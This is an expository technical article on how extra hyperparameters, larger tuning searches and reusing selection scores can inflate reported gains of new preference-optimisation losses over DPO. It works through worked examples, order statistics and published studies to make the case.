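# Extra hyperparameters as a confound in comparisons of preference-optimisation losses

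## What does a preference-optimisation loss leave to be tuned?

Preference optimisation is a late stage of training in which a language model that can already write learns from comparisons. In each comparison, a person or another model has marked one response to a prompt as better than another. A preference-optimisation loss is the formula that turns each comparison into a number, and training adjusts the model to make that number small. The usual baseline is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Researchers have since proposed alternatives, including *SLIME* (2026), and a paper that introduces a new loss usually reports that it beats DPO.

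Nearly all of these losses contain hyperparameters, which are numbers that the researcher sets before training. Theory provides little guidance on the right values, so people train several models with different values and keep the best model.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so researchers usually work with their logarithms. A response with log-probability −38 is more likely than one with −41.

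Preference training rarely starts from a raw model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which developers first carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary training on good example answers, and then train on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a preferred ("winning") response $y_w$ and a rejected ("losing") response $y_l$. Human labellers produced some of the standard datasets. For *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) built others automatically. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, a separate scoring model rated them, and the best and worst became the pair. The losses discussed here are offline, meaning that the pairs stay the same throughout training.

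Before DPO, the standard method first fitted a reward model to the pairs. It relied on the Bradley-Terry assumption, under which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is $\sigma$(difference in rewards), where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then raised the reward, minus a penalty of β times the model's divergence from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under this penalised objective has a closed form. One can turn that form round and write the reward in terms of the model itself, as β times a log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers share the prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

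$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big), \quad \text{where } \rho = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of it from before training. The log-ratio $\rho$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training started, with $\rho_w$ for the preferred response and $\rho_l$ for the rejected one. The loss falls when $\rho_w$ rises relative to $\rho_l$.

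Take one invented pair, partway through training:

| | Preferred (20 tokens) | Rejected (25 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −36 |
| Log-probability under the model in training | −38 | −41 |
| Log-ratio (the change) | +2 | −5 |

The gap between the log-ratios is 2 − (−5) = 7. With β = 0.1, the argument of σ is 0.7, so σ(0.7) = 0.67 and the loss is 0.40. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69, as it is for every pair and every β.

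### What β and the learning rate do

If β is 0.5 for the same pair, the argument becomes 3.5, σ is 0.97 and the loss is 0.03. The gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by 1 − σ, so this pair's weight drops from 0.33 at β = 0.1 to 0.03 at β = 0.5. At the larger β, training has little left to change for this pair. At β = 0.1, the gap would have to grow from 7 to 35 to reach the same point. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model.

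In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained models with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the smaller values gave longer responses on average. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, where they said they had not meaningfully tuned β, so their results might understate what DPO can do.

β is a weaker leash than its origin suggests. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that wins every recorded comparison against another. The Bradley-Terry model can only fit such data with an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. A dataset with a single label per pair looks just like this, even where a larger panel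 of people would have split 80 to 20. Real training stops long before that limit, and where it stops depends heavily on the learning rate.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, is not part of any loss formula, but every loss needs one. A rate that is too low leaves the model nearly unchanged after one pass over the data, while one that is too high can make both good and bad responses less likely. According to *KTO* (2024), which introduced one of the losses below, the quality of the final model is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other hyperparameter. The best rate for that loss is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the paper recommends 5e-6 (0.000005), against a DPO default of 5e-7. Meng and colleagues also found that the best rate differs from loss to loss, so giving two losses the same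 learning rate may favour one of them.

### What later losses add or change

In the table, $s$ is a response's log-probability under the model being trained, $\rho$ is its log-ratio to the reference model (the +2 and −5 above), and $n$ is its length in tokens. The last column gives each hyperparameter's neutral value, which switches off the hyperparameter's own term or, for a weight, leaves the balance unchanged.

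| Loss | Formula | Change from DPO | Loss-specific hyperparameters | Neutral value, and what remains there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l))$ | (baseline) | 1: β | none |
| R-DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\alpha(n_w-n_l))$ | length penalty | 2: β, α | α = 0: DPO |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta s_w/n_w-\beta s_l/n_l-\gamma)$ | no reference model, length averaging, target margin | 2: β, γ | γ = 0: SimPO without a margin |
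| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(s_w-s_l))-\lambda s_w$ | no reference model, added SFT term | 2: β, λ | λ = 0: DPO without a reference model |
| ORPO | $-s_w/n_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$, where $o=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $p=e^{s/n}$ | no reference model, odds in place of probabilities, length averaging, added SFT term | 1: λ | λ = 0: plain SFT |
| IPO | $(\rho_w-\rho_l-\frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ | squared loss with a fixed target | 1: τ | none |
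| KTO | good response: $\lambda_D(1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0)))$; bad response: $\lambda_U(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho)))$ | single responses in place of pairs | 3: β, $\lambda_D$, $\lambda_U$ | $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$: KTO with equal weights |

R-DPO makes the smallest change, adding a term proportional to the difference in length between the two responses, with coefficient α. Park and colleagues added it after finding that DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the training data. In the invented pair, the preferred response is 5 tokens shorter, so setting α to 0.01 lowers the argument of σ from 0.70 to 0.65, and the pair counts for slightly more in training. Pairs whose preferred response is longer count for less.

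SimPO (Simple Preference Optimisation) leaves two hyperparameters to tune, β and a margin γ. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and the preferred response must lead by γ before the loss becomes small. Meng and colleagues list having to tune γ by hand as a limitation. A β chosen for DPO doesn't carry over to SimPO, because per-token averages are much smaller in magnitude than sums over whole responses. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, whereas DPO papers commonly use 0.1 or less.

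CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimisation) and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimisation) also drop the reference model, and both add supervised training on the preferred response (*RainbowPO*, 2024). Each has a weight λ, but λ multiplies the supervised term in CPO and the preference term in *ORPO* (2024). Setting λ to zero therefore leaves only the preference term in CPO and only the supervised term in ORPO. The number of hyperparameters in ORPO also depends on the formulation. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) add a β inside ORPO's preference term, where β = 1 leaves the loss unchanged, so that they can tune it over the same kind of range as the other losses.

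Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation) to address the problem of unanimous labels. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a target gap of $1/(2\tau)$ and rises beyond it. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the invented pair, with its gap of 7, has overshot and the next update would narrow the gap. A larger τ lowers the target and keeps the model closer to the reference. β has the same role in DPO, so τ replaces β and is not an extra hyperparameter. τ has no neutral value, because no setting turns IPO's squared loss into DPO's logistic one.

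KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation) needs only a label of "good" or "bad" on each response. Its reference point $z_0$ comes from the training batch, so nobody tunes it. The weights $\lambda_D$ on good responses and $\lambda_U$ on bad ones exist for unbalanced data. With ten bad responses for every good one, *KTO* recommends $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. Only their ratio changes the balance, since multiplying both by the same factor rescales the whole loss.

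By this count, R-DPO, SimPO and CPO each have one more hyperparameter than DPO, KTO has two more, and IPO and ORPO have the same number as DPO. A study may not tune every hyperparameter that a loss has. Meng and colleagues, for instance, fixed λ at 1 for CPO and both weights at 1 for KTO, and tuned only β among the loss-specific hyperparameters of those two baselines.

### When the baseline sits inside the new loss

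A baseline is nested in a new loss if the new loss becomes the baseline when its extra hyperparameter is set to its neutral value. DPO is nested in R-DPO because setting α = 0 removes the length term and leaves exactly the DPO formula. Park and colleagues label their α = 0 runs "standard DPO". These runs are a clean control because two runs that differ only in α differ only in the length penalty.

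DPO is not a special case of SimPO. Even with γ = 0, SimPO has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over length. In the invented pair, the model in training gives the preferred response an average of −38/20 = −1.90 per token and the rejected one −41/25 = −1.64. With β = 2 and γ = 0, SimPO's argument is 2 × (−1.90 + 1.64) = −0.52 and the loss is 0.99. SimPO's reward is therefore higher for the rejected response, although DPO's is higher for the preferred one. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's own reward ranked correctly.

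They also rearranged the DPO formula to show that it already contains a margin, equal to β times the difference between the reference model's two log-probabilities. This margin varies by pair, and for the invented pair it is 0.1 × (−40 + 36) = −0.4. SimPO replaces it with a single constant, γ, for all pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues observe that one can treat SimPO as a loss with a uniform reference model, which assigns every token the same probability. Such a model contributes the same amount per token to both responses, so it cancels out after length averaging, and no value of γ can restore the effect of the real reference model.

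### Searching for a configuration and scoring the result

A configuration assigns a value to every hyperparameter, and testing it takes one training run. In a grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and trains a model on every combination. For DPO, three values of β and four learning rates make 12 runs. R-DPO has an extra hyperparameter, α, and trying four values of it raises the total to 48. In a random search, the researcher fixes the number of runs first and draws each configuration at random from the allowed ranges. An extra hyperparameter then requires no extra runs, but the same number of runs covers the larger space more thinly. Grid searches are common in this literature. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, swept at least six values of β and four learning rates in each scenario of their β comparison.

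A configuration can also include choices unrelated to the loss. Meng and colleagues tried three batch sizes and up to three passes over the data, then fixed both for all methods. For one setup, they also tried five sampling temperatures (which control how random the model's test answers are) with DPO, then used the chosen temperature for every loss.

Researchers usually score a trained model by having it answer a fixed set of prompts and using a stronger model to judge its answers against those of a fixed baseline model. The two main benchmarks are AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Its main metric is the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts, with an older GPT-4 as baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and its standard win rate is not corrected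 for length.

Correcting for answer length can reverse a ranking. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with CPO and DPO, the CPO model gave far longer answers. It had a higher raw win rate than the DPO model on AlpacaEval 2 (28.8% to 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (23.8% to 26.8%). On Arena-Hard, the CPO model had the higher win rate (22.6% to 16.3%).

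These scores are noisy because the number of prompts is limited. In the same experiments, the standard deviation of the AlpacaEval 2 win rate ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard mostly extended one to two points either side of the score. If two models each have a standard deviation of 1.4 points and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between them is about 2 points. The actual value is probably somewhat lower because both models answer the same prompts. These errors describe a single trained model, and retraining with a different random seed would add more variation.

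Prompt noise alone does not explain the larger gaps in the literature. On the Mistral-7B base model, Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO. But the search ranges differ as well as the losses, with twelve listed combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three listed values of β for DPO. A wider search is more likely to find better settings, and also to select a score that is high by luck.

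The search is therefore a possible confound, meaning a factor that varies with the one under study and can change the outcome by itself. If a school tries a new textbook only in classes that also get an extra hour of teaching, better marks in those classes do not show that the textbook works. Similarly, a gain reported for a new preference-optimisation loss could come from the loss or from the search.

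## How can an extra hyperparameter raise a score without a better loss?

A new loss that is exactly as good as DPO can still get a higher score. Researchers may have tried more configurations for it, or searched a set that contains DPO's best configuration along with many others. They may have published the same noisy score that they used to pick the best configuration. The new hyperparameter may also have compensated for a bad setting of an old one. These effects mix in a real search, but each is calculated differently.

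### More tries

The earlier example had grids of 12 configurations for DPO and 48 for R-DPO, the same totals that Meng and colleagues' listed values give. If α were useless and every run's score were an independent draw from one normal distribution, the best of R-DPO's 48 scores would still tend to beat the best of DPO's 12.

To see by how much, let Φ(x) be the probability that one standard normal draw falls below x. The highest of n draws is below x only if all n are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value:

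$$E[M_n] = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where φ is the normal bell curve. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) has the general version of this integral, for the second-highest draw, the third and so on. A computer evaluates it easily. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists 3.258 standard deviations as the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 12 draws. By symmetry the expected maximum is half of that, or 1.63. For 48 draws, a formula due to Blom gives 2.23, and according to R Documentation's *evNormOrdStats* the formula is accurate to the second decimal for samples of nine or more.

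The difference is 0.60 standard deviations, so if scores within a search have a standard deviation of 2 points, the larger search gains about 1.2 points from its size alone. That is a large gain in this literature. For example, Meng and colleagues report that R-DPO's length-controlled win rate is 2.3, 0.5 and 0.8 points above DPO's in three of their setups and 0.6 points below it in the fourth.

The gain from extra tries shrinks quickly. Going from one try to 12 adds 1.63 standard deviations, going from 12 to 48 adds 0.60, and another fourfold increase, to 192, adds only about 0.5. An imbalance between 3 runs and 12 therefore matters more than one between 48 and 192.

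The same arithmetic applies when a company tests several versions of a model and publishes the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and found that testing 20 private variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. On the site's Elo-like scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes.

The scores of real configurations are not independent, which makes the effect smaller. Two runs with the same β and learning rate but slightly different α produce similar models. In the extreme case, where α does nothing and the random seed is fixed, the 48 runs are 12 models trained four times each, so the best score of the 48 equals the best of the 12.

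A simple model covers the cases in between. Write each standardised score as a part F that all runs share and a part ε that belongs to one run:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i, \qquad E[\max_i S_i] = \sqrt{1-\rho}\;E[M_n]$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two scores. The shared part raises or lowers every run equally, so choosing the maximum gains nothing from it. With ρ = 0.5 the 1.2-point gain falls to 0.85, and with ρ = 0.9 it falls to 0.38. This correction does not apply if the 2-point spread was computed across the runs of a single grid, because that spread already excludes the shared part. In that case, only the clustering of neighbouring configurations reduces the gain further.

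Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use a model of this kind to ask how large a lead must be when a developer has picked the best of several private variants. They use 27 variants as their example because Meta tested that many before releasing Llama 4. The minimum lead for 27 related variants is the same as for 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

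They also measured correlations between fine-tuned versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that the correlation depends on how the score is calculated. It was about 0.90 when all test questions were pooled, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmarks, because the smaller benchmark contributed 91% of the variance in that average and the versions' results were less correlated on it. When they resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the figure rose to 0.92. These are accuracy benchmarks, so none of the numbers applies directly to a judged win rate such as AlpacaEval 2, and the size of the discount for a preference-optimisation grid is uncertain.

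### A larger search that contains the baseline

If the R-DPO grid includes α = 0, every DPO configuration is in it. Call the DPO configurations $C_0$ and the R-DPO configurations $C_1$. The highest score in a set can never be lower than the highest score in part of that set:

$$\max_{c \in C_1} S(c) \;\ge\; \max_{c \in C_0} S(c) \quad \text{whenever } C_0 \subseteq C_1$$

The inequality holds for any selection score S, however noisy, even if the length penalty doesn't help. The extended loss therefore always scores at least as high as DPO on S, provided the researcher reuses the DPO runs. Retraining them with another seed draws new noise, and the inequality then holds only on average.

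Something similar happens in linear regression. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a regression accounts for. Adding a variable never lowers it, because least squares can always give the new variable a coefficient of zero and recover the old fit. In practice the coefficient is almost never exactly zero, so R² rises. With 21 observations, a column of random numbers as the only variable gives an average R² of 0.05. Statisticians correct for this with adjusted R², which includes a penalty for each added variable, but a table of best scores has no such correction for extra hyperparameters.

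The guarantee disappears when the search leaves out the neutral value. The α values that Meng and colleagues list for R-DPO range from 0.05 to 1.0 and so exclude 0. R-DPO could therefore score below DPO, and on the Llama-3 base model it did (17.6% against 18.2%). If the list had included α = 0, the search could have returned the DPO model itself.

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) made this argument for optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*. Momentum adds a multiple of the previous update to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic optimiser, so setting that multiple to zero recovers SGD. Adam, the usual choice for language models, can imitate momentum if ε, a normally small constant in its formula, is very large. With enough tuning, the more general optimiser can never do worse, and it never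 did in their experiments, which used tens to hundreds of runs per task.

Choi and colleagues make two points about optimisers that also apply to losses. The first is that a method with more hyperparameters may take more work to tune, so there should be a reason for adding them beyond the guarantee. The second is that Adam with ε at its default and Adam with ε tuned are different optimisers, because the second is a larger family. By the same logic, SimPO with γ fixed in advance and SimPO with γ tuned on this benchmark are different methods, even though they share a formula.

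### Choosing and reporting on the same score

Split the score of configuration i into its true quality and an error:

$$S_i = q_i + e_i$$

The error in a score averages zero for a configuration picked in advance, but it averages above zero for the highest-scoring configuration, which ranked first partly because its error was favourable. Suppose all configurations are equally good and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, which is about the noise on AlpacaEval 2. On average, the highest-scoring of 12 configurations will look 1.63 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 48 will look 2.23 points better. If the researcher scores both winners on fresh prompts, they will do equally well on average.

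Configurations usually also differ in quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of the winner's expected lead over the average configuration that comes from error equals error's share of the total variance. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the total variance is 4 and the error variance is 1, so a quarter of the expected lead is luck.

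| Runs | Expected lead of the best score over the average (points) | Part that is quality | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.27 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 3.26 | 2.44 | 0.81 |
| 48 | 4.47 | 3.35 | 1.12 |

Of the 1.2-point gap between 12 runs and 48, about 0.3 would disappear on fresh prompts. The other 0.9 would remain because the longer search found a better model. That gain can't be attributed to the loss, since under these assumptions 36 more runs of DPO would have produced it too. Using separate data for selection and reporting removes the 0.3 due to luck but not the 0.9 due to the larger search.

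Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much luck affects the top scores on public leaderboards. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Across 14 benchmarks, with 200 splits of each, the error in the top model's score averaged 2.38 points. They also estimated the bias on full leaderboards by resampling, and the corrections vary with the number of tasks and the number of close contenders. The correction lowers the score of the AlpacaEval 2 leader, out of 208 models, only from 77.83 to 77.29, but it lowers the leader's score on a benchmark with 50 tasks by 3.86 points.

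Xu and colleagues' estimate of half a point can't be taken as the right correction for a hyperparameter search on AlpacaEval 2. The configurations in one grid are closer in quality than the models on a leaderboard, so more of them have a chance of scoring highest, which increases the bias. Their errors are also more alike, which reduces it. The estimate also holds the models' answers and the judge's verdicts fixed, so it excludes the noise from generating new answers or running the judge again.

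Noise in the selection score also leads people to pick worse configurations, and the number of hyperparameters directly affects this. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared two versions of a classifier on 13 datasets. The simple version has one scale parameter for all input features. The flexible version has a separate scale for each feature, up to 60 in total, and reduces to the simple one when all the scales are equal. They tuned each version to minimise its leave-one-out error, which is found by predicting each training example from all the others. They then measured the error rate on separate test data.

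The flexible version had the better selection score on 11 of the 13 datasets, but the worse test error on 8 of those 11. The largest reversal was on the heart-disease data, which have only 170 training examples. The selection error fell from 42.6 to 37.0 while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. On the other two datasets the flexible version had the worse selection score, which the nesting argument rules out for an exhaustive search. This probably happened because Cawley and Talbot used a step-by-step search that can stop before it reaches the best setting.

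These datasets are tiny by the standards of language models, and one extra hyperparameter is far fewer than 60. Cawley (2012) later made the general point, in *Over-Fitting in Model Selection and Its Avoidance*, that each added hyperparameter makes the noise in the selection score easier to exploit. But having few hyperparameters does not protect against the simpler error of reporting results on the data used for tuning. When Cawley and Talbot tuned two hyperparameters on all the data and then estimated the error on parts of the same data, the estimate was too optimistic on all 13 datasets, by up to 1.2 percentage points. This bias was often as large as the difference between competing algorithms.

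A difference between methods can look statistically significant and still depend on which hyperparameters were tuned, so more test data would not fix everything. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2017) that trained an image classifier with several optimisers. They first tuned Adam's learning rate and left its other hyperparameters at their defaults, as in the original. SGD beat Adam, and the confidence intervals were narrow enough to make its lead look statistically significant. When they tuned Adam's ε as well, the difference essentially vanished.

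They call this "hyperparameter deception", and it can happen without any noise. A significance test covers random variation between runs, but not the researcher's choice of which values to search, which isn't drawn from a known distribution. In this case the baseline had the neglected hyperparameter. A paper that tries a fourth or fifth value for its new loss but leaves DPO's β at a default makes the same kind of comparison.

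### A new hyperparameter can repair an old one

Sometimes the new hyperparameter improves training only because it corrects a poor value of another hyperparameter. SimPO's γ is a good example because we can trace its effect on each preference pair.

Like DPO, SimPO gives each pair a weight in the gradient. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for SimPO's rewards for the two responses, each being β times the average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues derive the weight as

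$$\sigma\big(\gamma - (r_w - r_l)\big)$$

If the two responses in a pair have equal rewards, the weight is σ(0) = 0.50 without a margin and σ(1.4) = 0.80 with γ = 1.4, so the margin makes training on this pair 60% stronger. With plain SGD, and if the rewards were equal within every pair, this would be exactly equivalent to raising the learning rate by 60%.

Adam changes this, and Meng and colleagues used Adam for all their experiments. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If every gradient becomes 1.6 times as large, so do both the numerator and the denominator, and the update stays the same apart from the tiny effect of ε. A uniform increase in the weights therefore does nothing. What γ can still change is the weight of one pair relative to another:

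| Reward gap $r_w - r_l$ | Weight at γ = 0 | Weight at γ = 1.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 3.8 |

The margin multiplies the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so these pairs keep influencing training for longer. It barely affects pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

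Lowering β has a similar effect to raising γ. Suppose the rejected response leads by 0.5 in average log-probability in one pair, and the preferred response leads by 0.5 in another. With β = 2 and γ = 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the wrongly ranked pair counts 2.7 times as much. Raising γ to 1.4 changes the weights to 0.92 and 0.60, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Keeping γ at 0 and lowering β to 0.85 gives the same ratio, with weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The overall scale of the weights doesn't matter under Adam, so the two settings are equivalent for these two pairs.

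Someone who holds β at 2 and searches over γ could therefore credit the margin with an improvement that a lower β would also have brought. But no single β reproduces the margin's effect on all three pairs once we add a third, in which the preferred response leads by 1.5. Its weight relative to the pair with a lead of 0.5 is 0.28 with the margin and 0.55 with the lower β. γ therefore does add something beyond what a change in β can provide, and only retuning β can show how much of a measured gain comes from that addition.

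In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same entanglement in terms of β. In SimPO, as in DPO, a large β filters out pairs that the model already ranks well. When the preferred response leads by 0.5 in average log-probability, the gradient is close to zero with β = 10 but not with β = 5. They also trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, with three values of γ. On data where the two responses were close in reward, with β = 2, the win rate was 3.2% at γ = 6, 46.9% at γ = 3 and 49.5% at γ = 1. On data with large reward gaps, with β = 10, it stayed between 30% and 32%.

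Fan and colleagues conclude that the right γ depends on the data. But β also differed between their two experiments, and that could also explain their results. SimPO's target margin in average log-probability is γ/β, which ranged from 0.5 to 3 in the first experiment and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the second, so the ranges hardly overlap. Either way, a researcher who tests γ at only one value of β learns little about γ by itself.

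### When the extra freedom is worth having

Sometimes an added hyperparameter does produce a better model, because the larger family contains better models and the search finds them. This clearly happened on "image", one of Cawley and Talbot's 13 datasets, which has 1,300 training examples and 18 features. Using separate scales for the features cut the test error from 2.99% to 2.19%. The selection score improved too, but it also improved on datasets where the test error rose, so separate test data were needed to tell the cases apart.

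The evidence for γ is mixed. When Meng and colleagues set it to 0, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% on the Mistral-7B base model and from 32.1% to 30.9% on the instruction-tuned version. The 1.2-point drop is no larger than the noise. The 4.7-point drop is hard to attribute to luck, since noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 points would raise the best score among 48 equally good configurations by only about 2.7 points. The win rate also rose and then fell as they increased γ, which is more convincing than one isolated high score. But if they kept β and the learning rate at the values chosen for SimPO with its margin, the version without the margin was at a disadvantage, and retuning would recover part of the 4.7 points.

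Even without the margin γ, SimPO scored 1.7 points higher than DPO on the base model and 4.1 points higher on the instruction-tuned one. The remaining possible causes of that lead are the other changes in the loss and the way each method was tuned.

### Three meanings of "better"

"Loss E is better than loss F" can mean that E's best possible configuration beats F's. It can also mean that E gives the better result after a search of a certain size, or for someone who picks one sensible configuration and trains once. E can be better in one of these senses while F is better in another.

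*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary optimisers, one with a high but narrow peak and one that does fairly well at almost every setting. To put numbers on this, suppose one configuration in 20 gives loss E a win rate of 30% and the rest give 20%, while loss F gives 25% at every setting. With k random tries, the expected best win rate for E is (30 − 10 × 0.95ᵏ)%.

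| Claim | Loss E | Loss F |
|---|---|---|
| Typical result (one random configuration) | 20.5% | 25% |
| Expected best of 12 | 24.6% | 25% |
| Expected best of 48 | 29.1% | 25% |
| Best attainable | 30% | 25% |

F is ahead when each loss gets up to 13 runs, and E is ahead from 14 onwards. A paper that gives E 48 runs and F 12 would report that E leads by about 4 points, even though F would lead if both had 12 runs.

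The nesting argument applies only to the best attainable result, which an extra hyperparameter cannot lower if its neutral value is available. The extra hyperparameter can easily lower the typical result, and can also lower the best result of a short search, because most of its values may be bad. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues make this objection to Choi and colleagues, whose comparison, in their view, applies to an unlimited tuning budget. In Prabhu Teja S and colleagues' own tests on nine tasks, tuning more hyperparameters became more useful as the budget grew, but even at large budgets the most reliable choice was Adam with only the learning rate tuned.

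The typical result and the result at a given budget both depend on the range of values searched. Searching α from 0 to 0.1 is very different from searching it from 0 to 100, even though the formula is the same. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues therefore treat the range as part of the method and want the method's inventors to specify it. Choi and colleagues instead chose ranges for each task after preliminary runs. This is closer to what a careful practitioner does, but the effort spent finding the ranges is not counted in the search budget.

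## How much can tuning alone change a loss's score?

The calculations so far used a standard deviation of 2 points for the variation in scores between configurations. Researchers can measure the real spread by keeping the loss fixed and changing only its hyperparameters, so that any difference in score comes from the configuration or from noise. For DPO, the difference in score between a good and a bad configuration can exceed the entire gain from DPO training.

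### One loss and 70 configurations

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B). Each model went through supervised fine-tuning, then one pass of DPO over about 259,000 preference pairs from the Dolci dataset. For each size, they varied only the learning rate and β. All sizes shared nine configurations, which combined learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then extended the grids towards promising learning rates, which gave 10 to 18 configurations per size and 70 in total.

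They scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a judge model compares answers: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench (80 multi-turn conversations) and an Elo rating from comparisons with a pool of other models. The other seven are static benchmarks, with fixed correct answers or rules that a program can check. They cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following format instructions.

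At 4B, the best and worst of 16 DPO configurations differ by about 295 Elo points, so the best should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the starting model is 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate. The worst configurations scored below the starting model. If the 176 points refer to the best configuration, the worst was about 119 points below the starting model.

The 295-point gap between the best and worst of the 16 configurations overstates the likely bias in a published comparison, because nobody would choose the worst one as a baseline. For a rough estimate of the bias, we can treat the 16 scores as draws from a normal distribution. The highest and lowest of 16 draws are on average 3.53 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation would be about 84 points. The best of 16 configurations would then score about 150 points above the average configuration and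 about 60 points above the best of four.

A lead of 60 points means winning 59% of comparisons. For comparison, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes HyPO, a variant of DPO, and reports that it wins 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO, equivalent to a 41-point lead. The 60-point estimate may be too high, because a few very bad configurations can account for much of the range, in which case trying more configurations gains less. Some of the range is also noise, because Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with a single random seed, and the Elo rating involves random sampling by both the model and the judge.

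### Borrowed settings

A researcher who is short of compute may take DPO's settings from an earlier paper. To measure what this costs, Mahadik and colleagues put all benchmarks on a common scale, averaged them and calculated a normalised regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the chosen configuration}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

The regret is 0 for the best configuration in the grid and 1 for the worst. For example, if the best and worst scores were 295 points apart, a configuration 59 points below the best would have a regret of 0.2.

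Among the nine shared configurations, the best one for the 1.7B model had a regret of 0.997 on the 4B model, which made it almost the worst choice there. The best one for the 0.6B model had a regret of only 0.29 on the 8B model, despite the much larger difference in size. Moving the 4B model's best configuration to the 14B model gave a regret of 0.78, while the reverse move gave 0.25. Choosing a configuration for the 4B model from its own scores after 30% of training gave a regret of zero.

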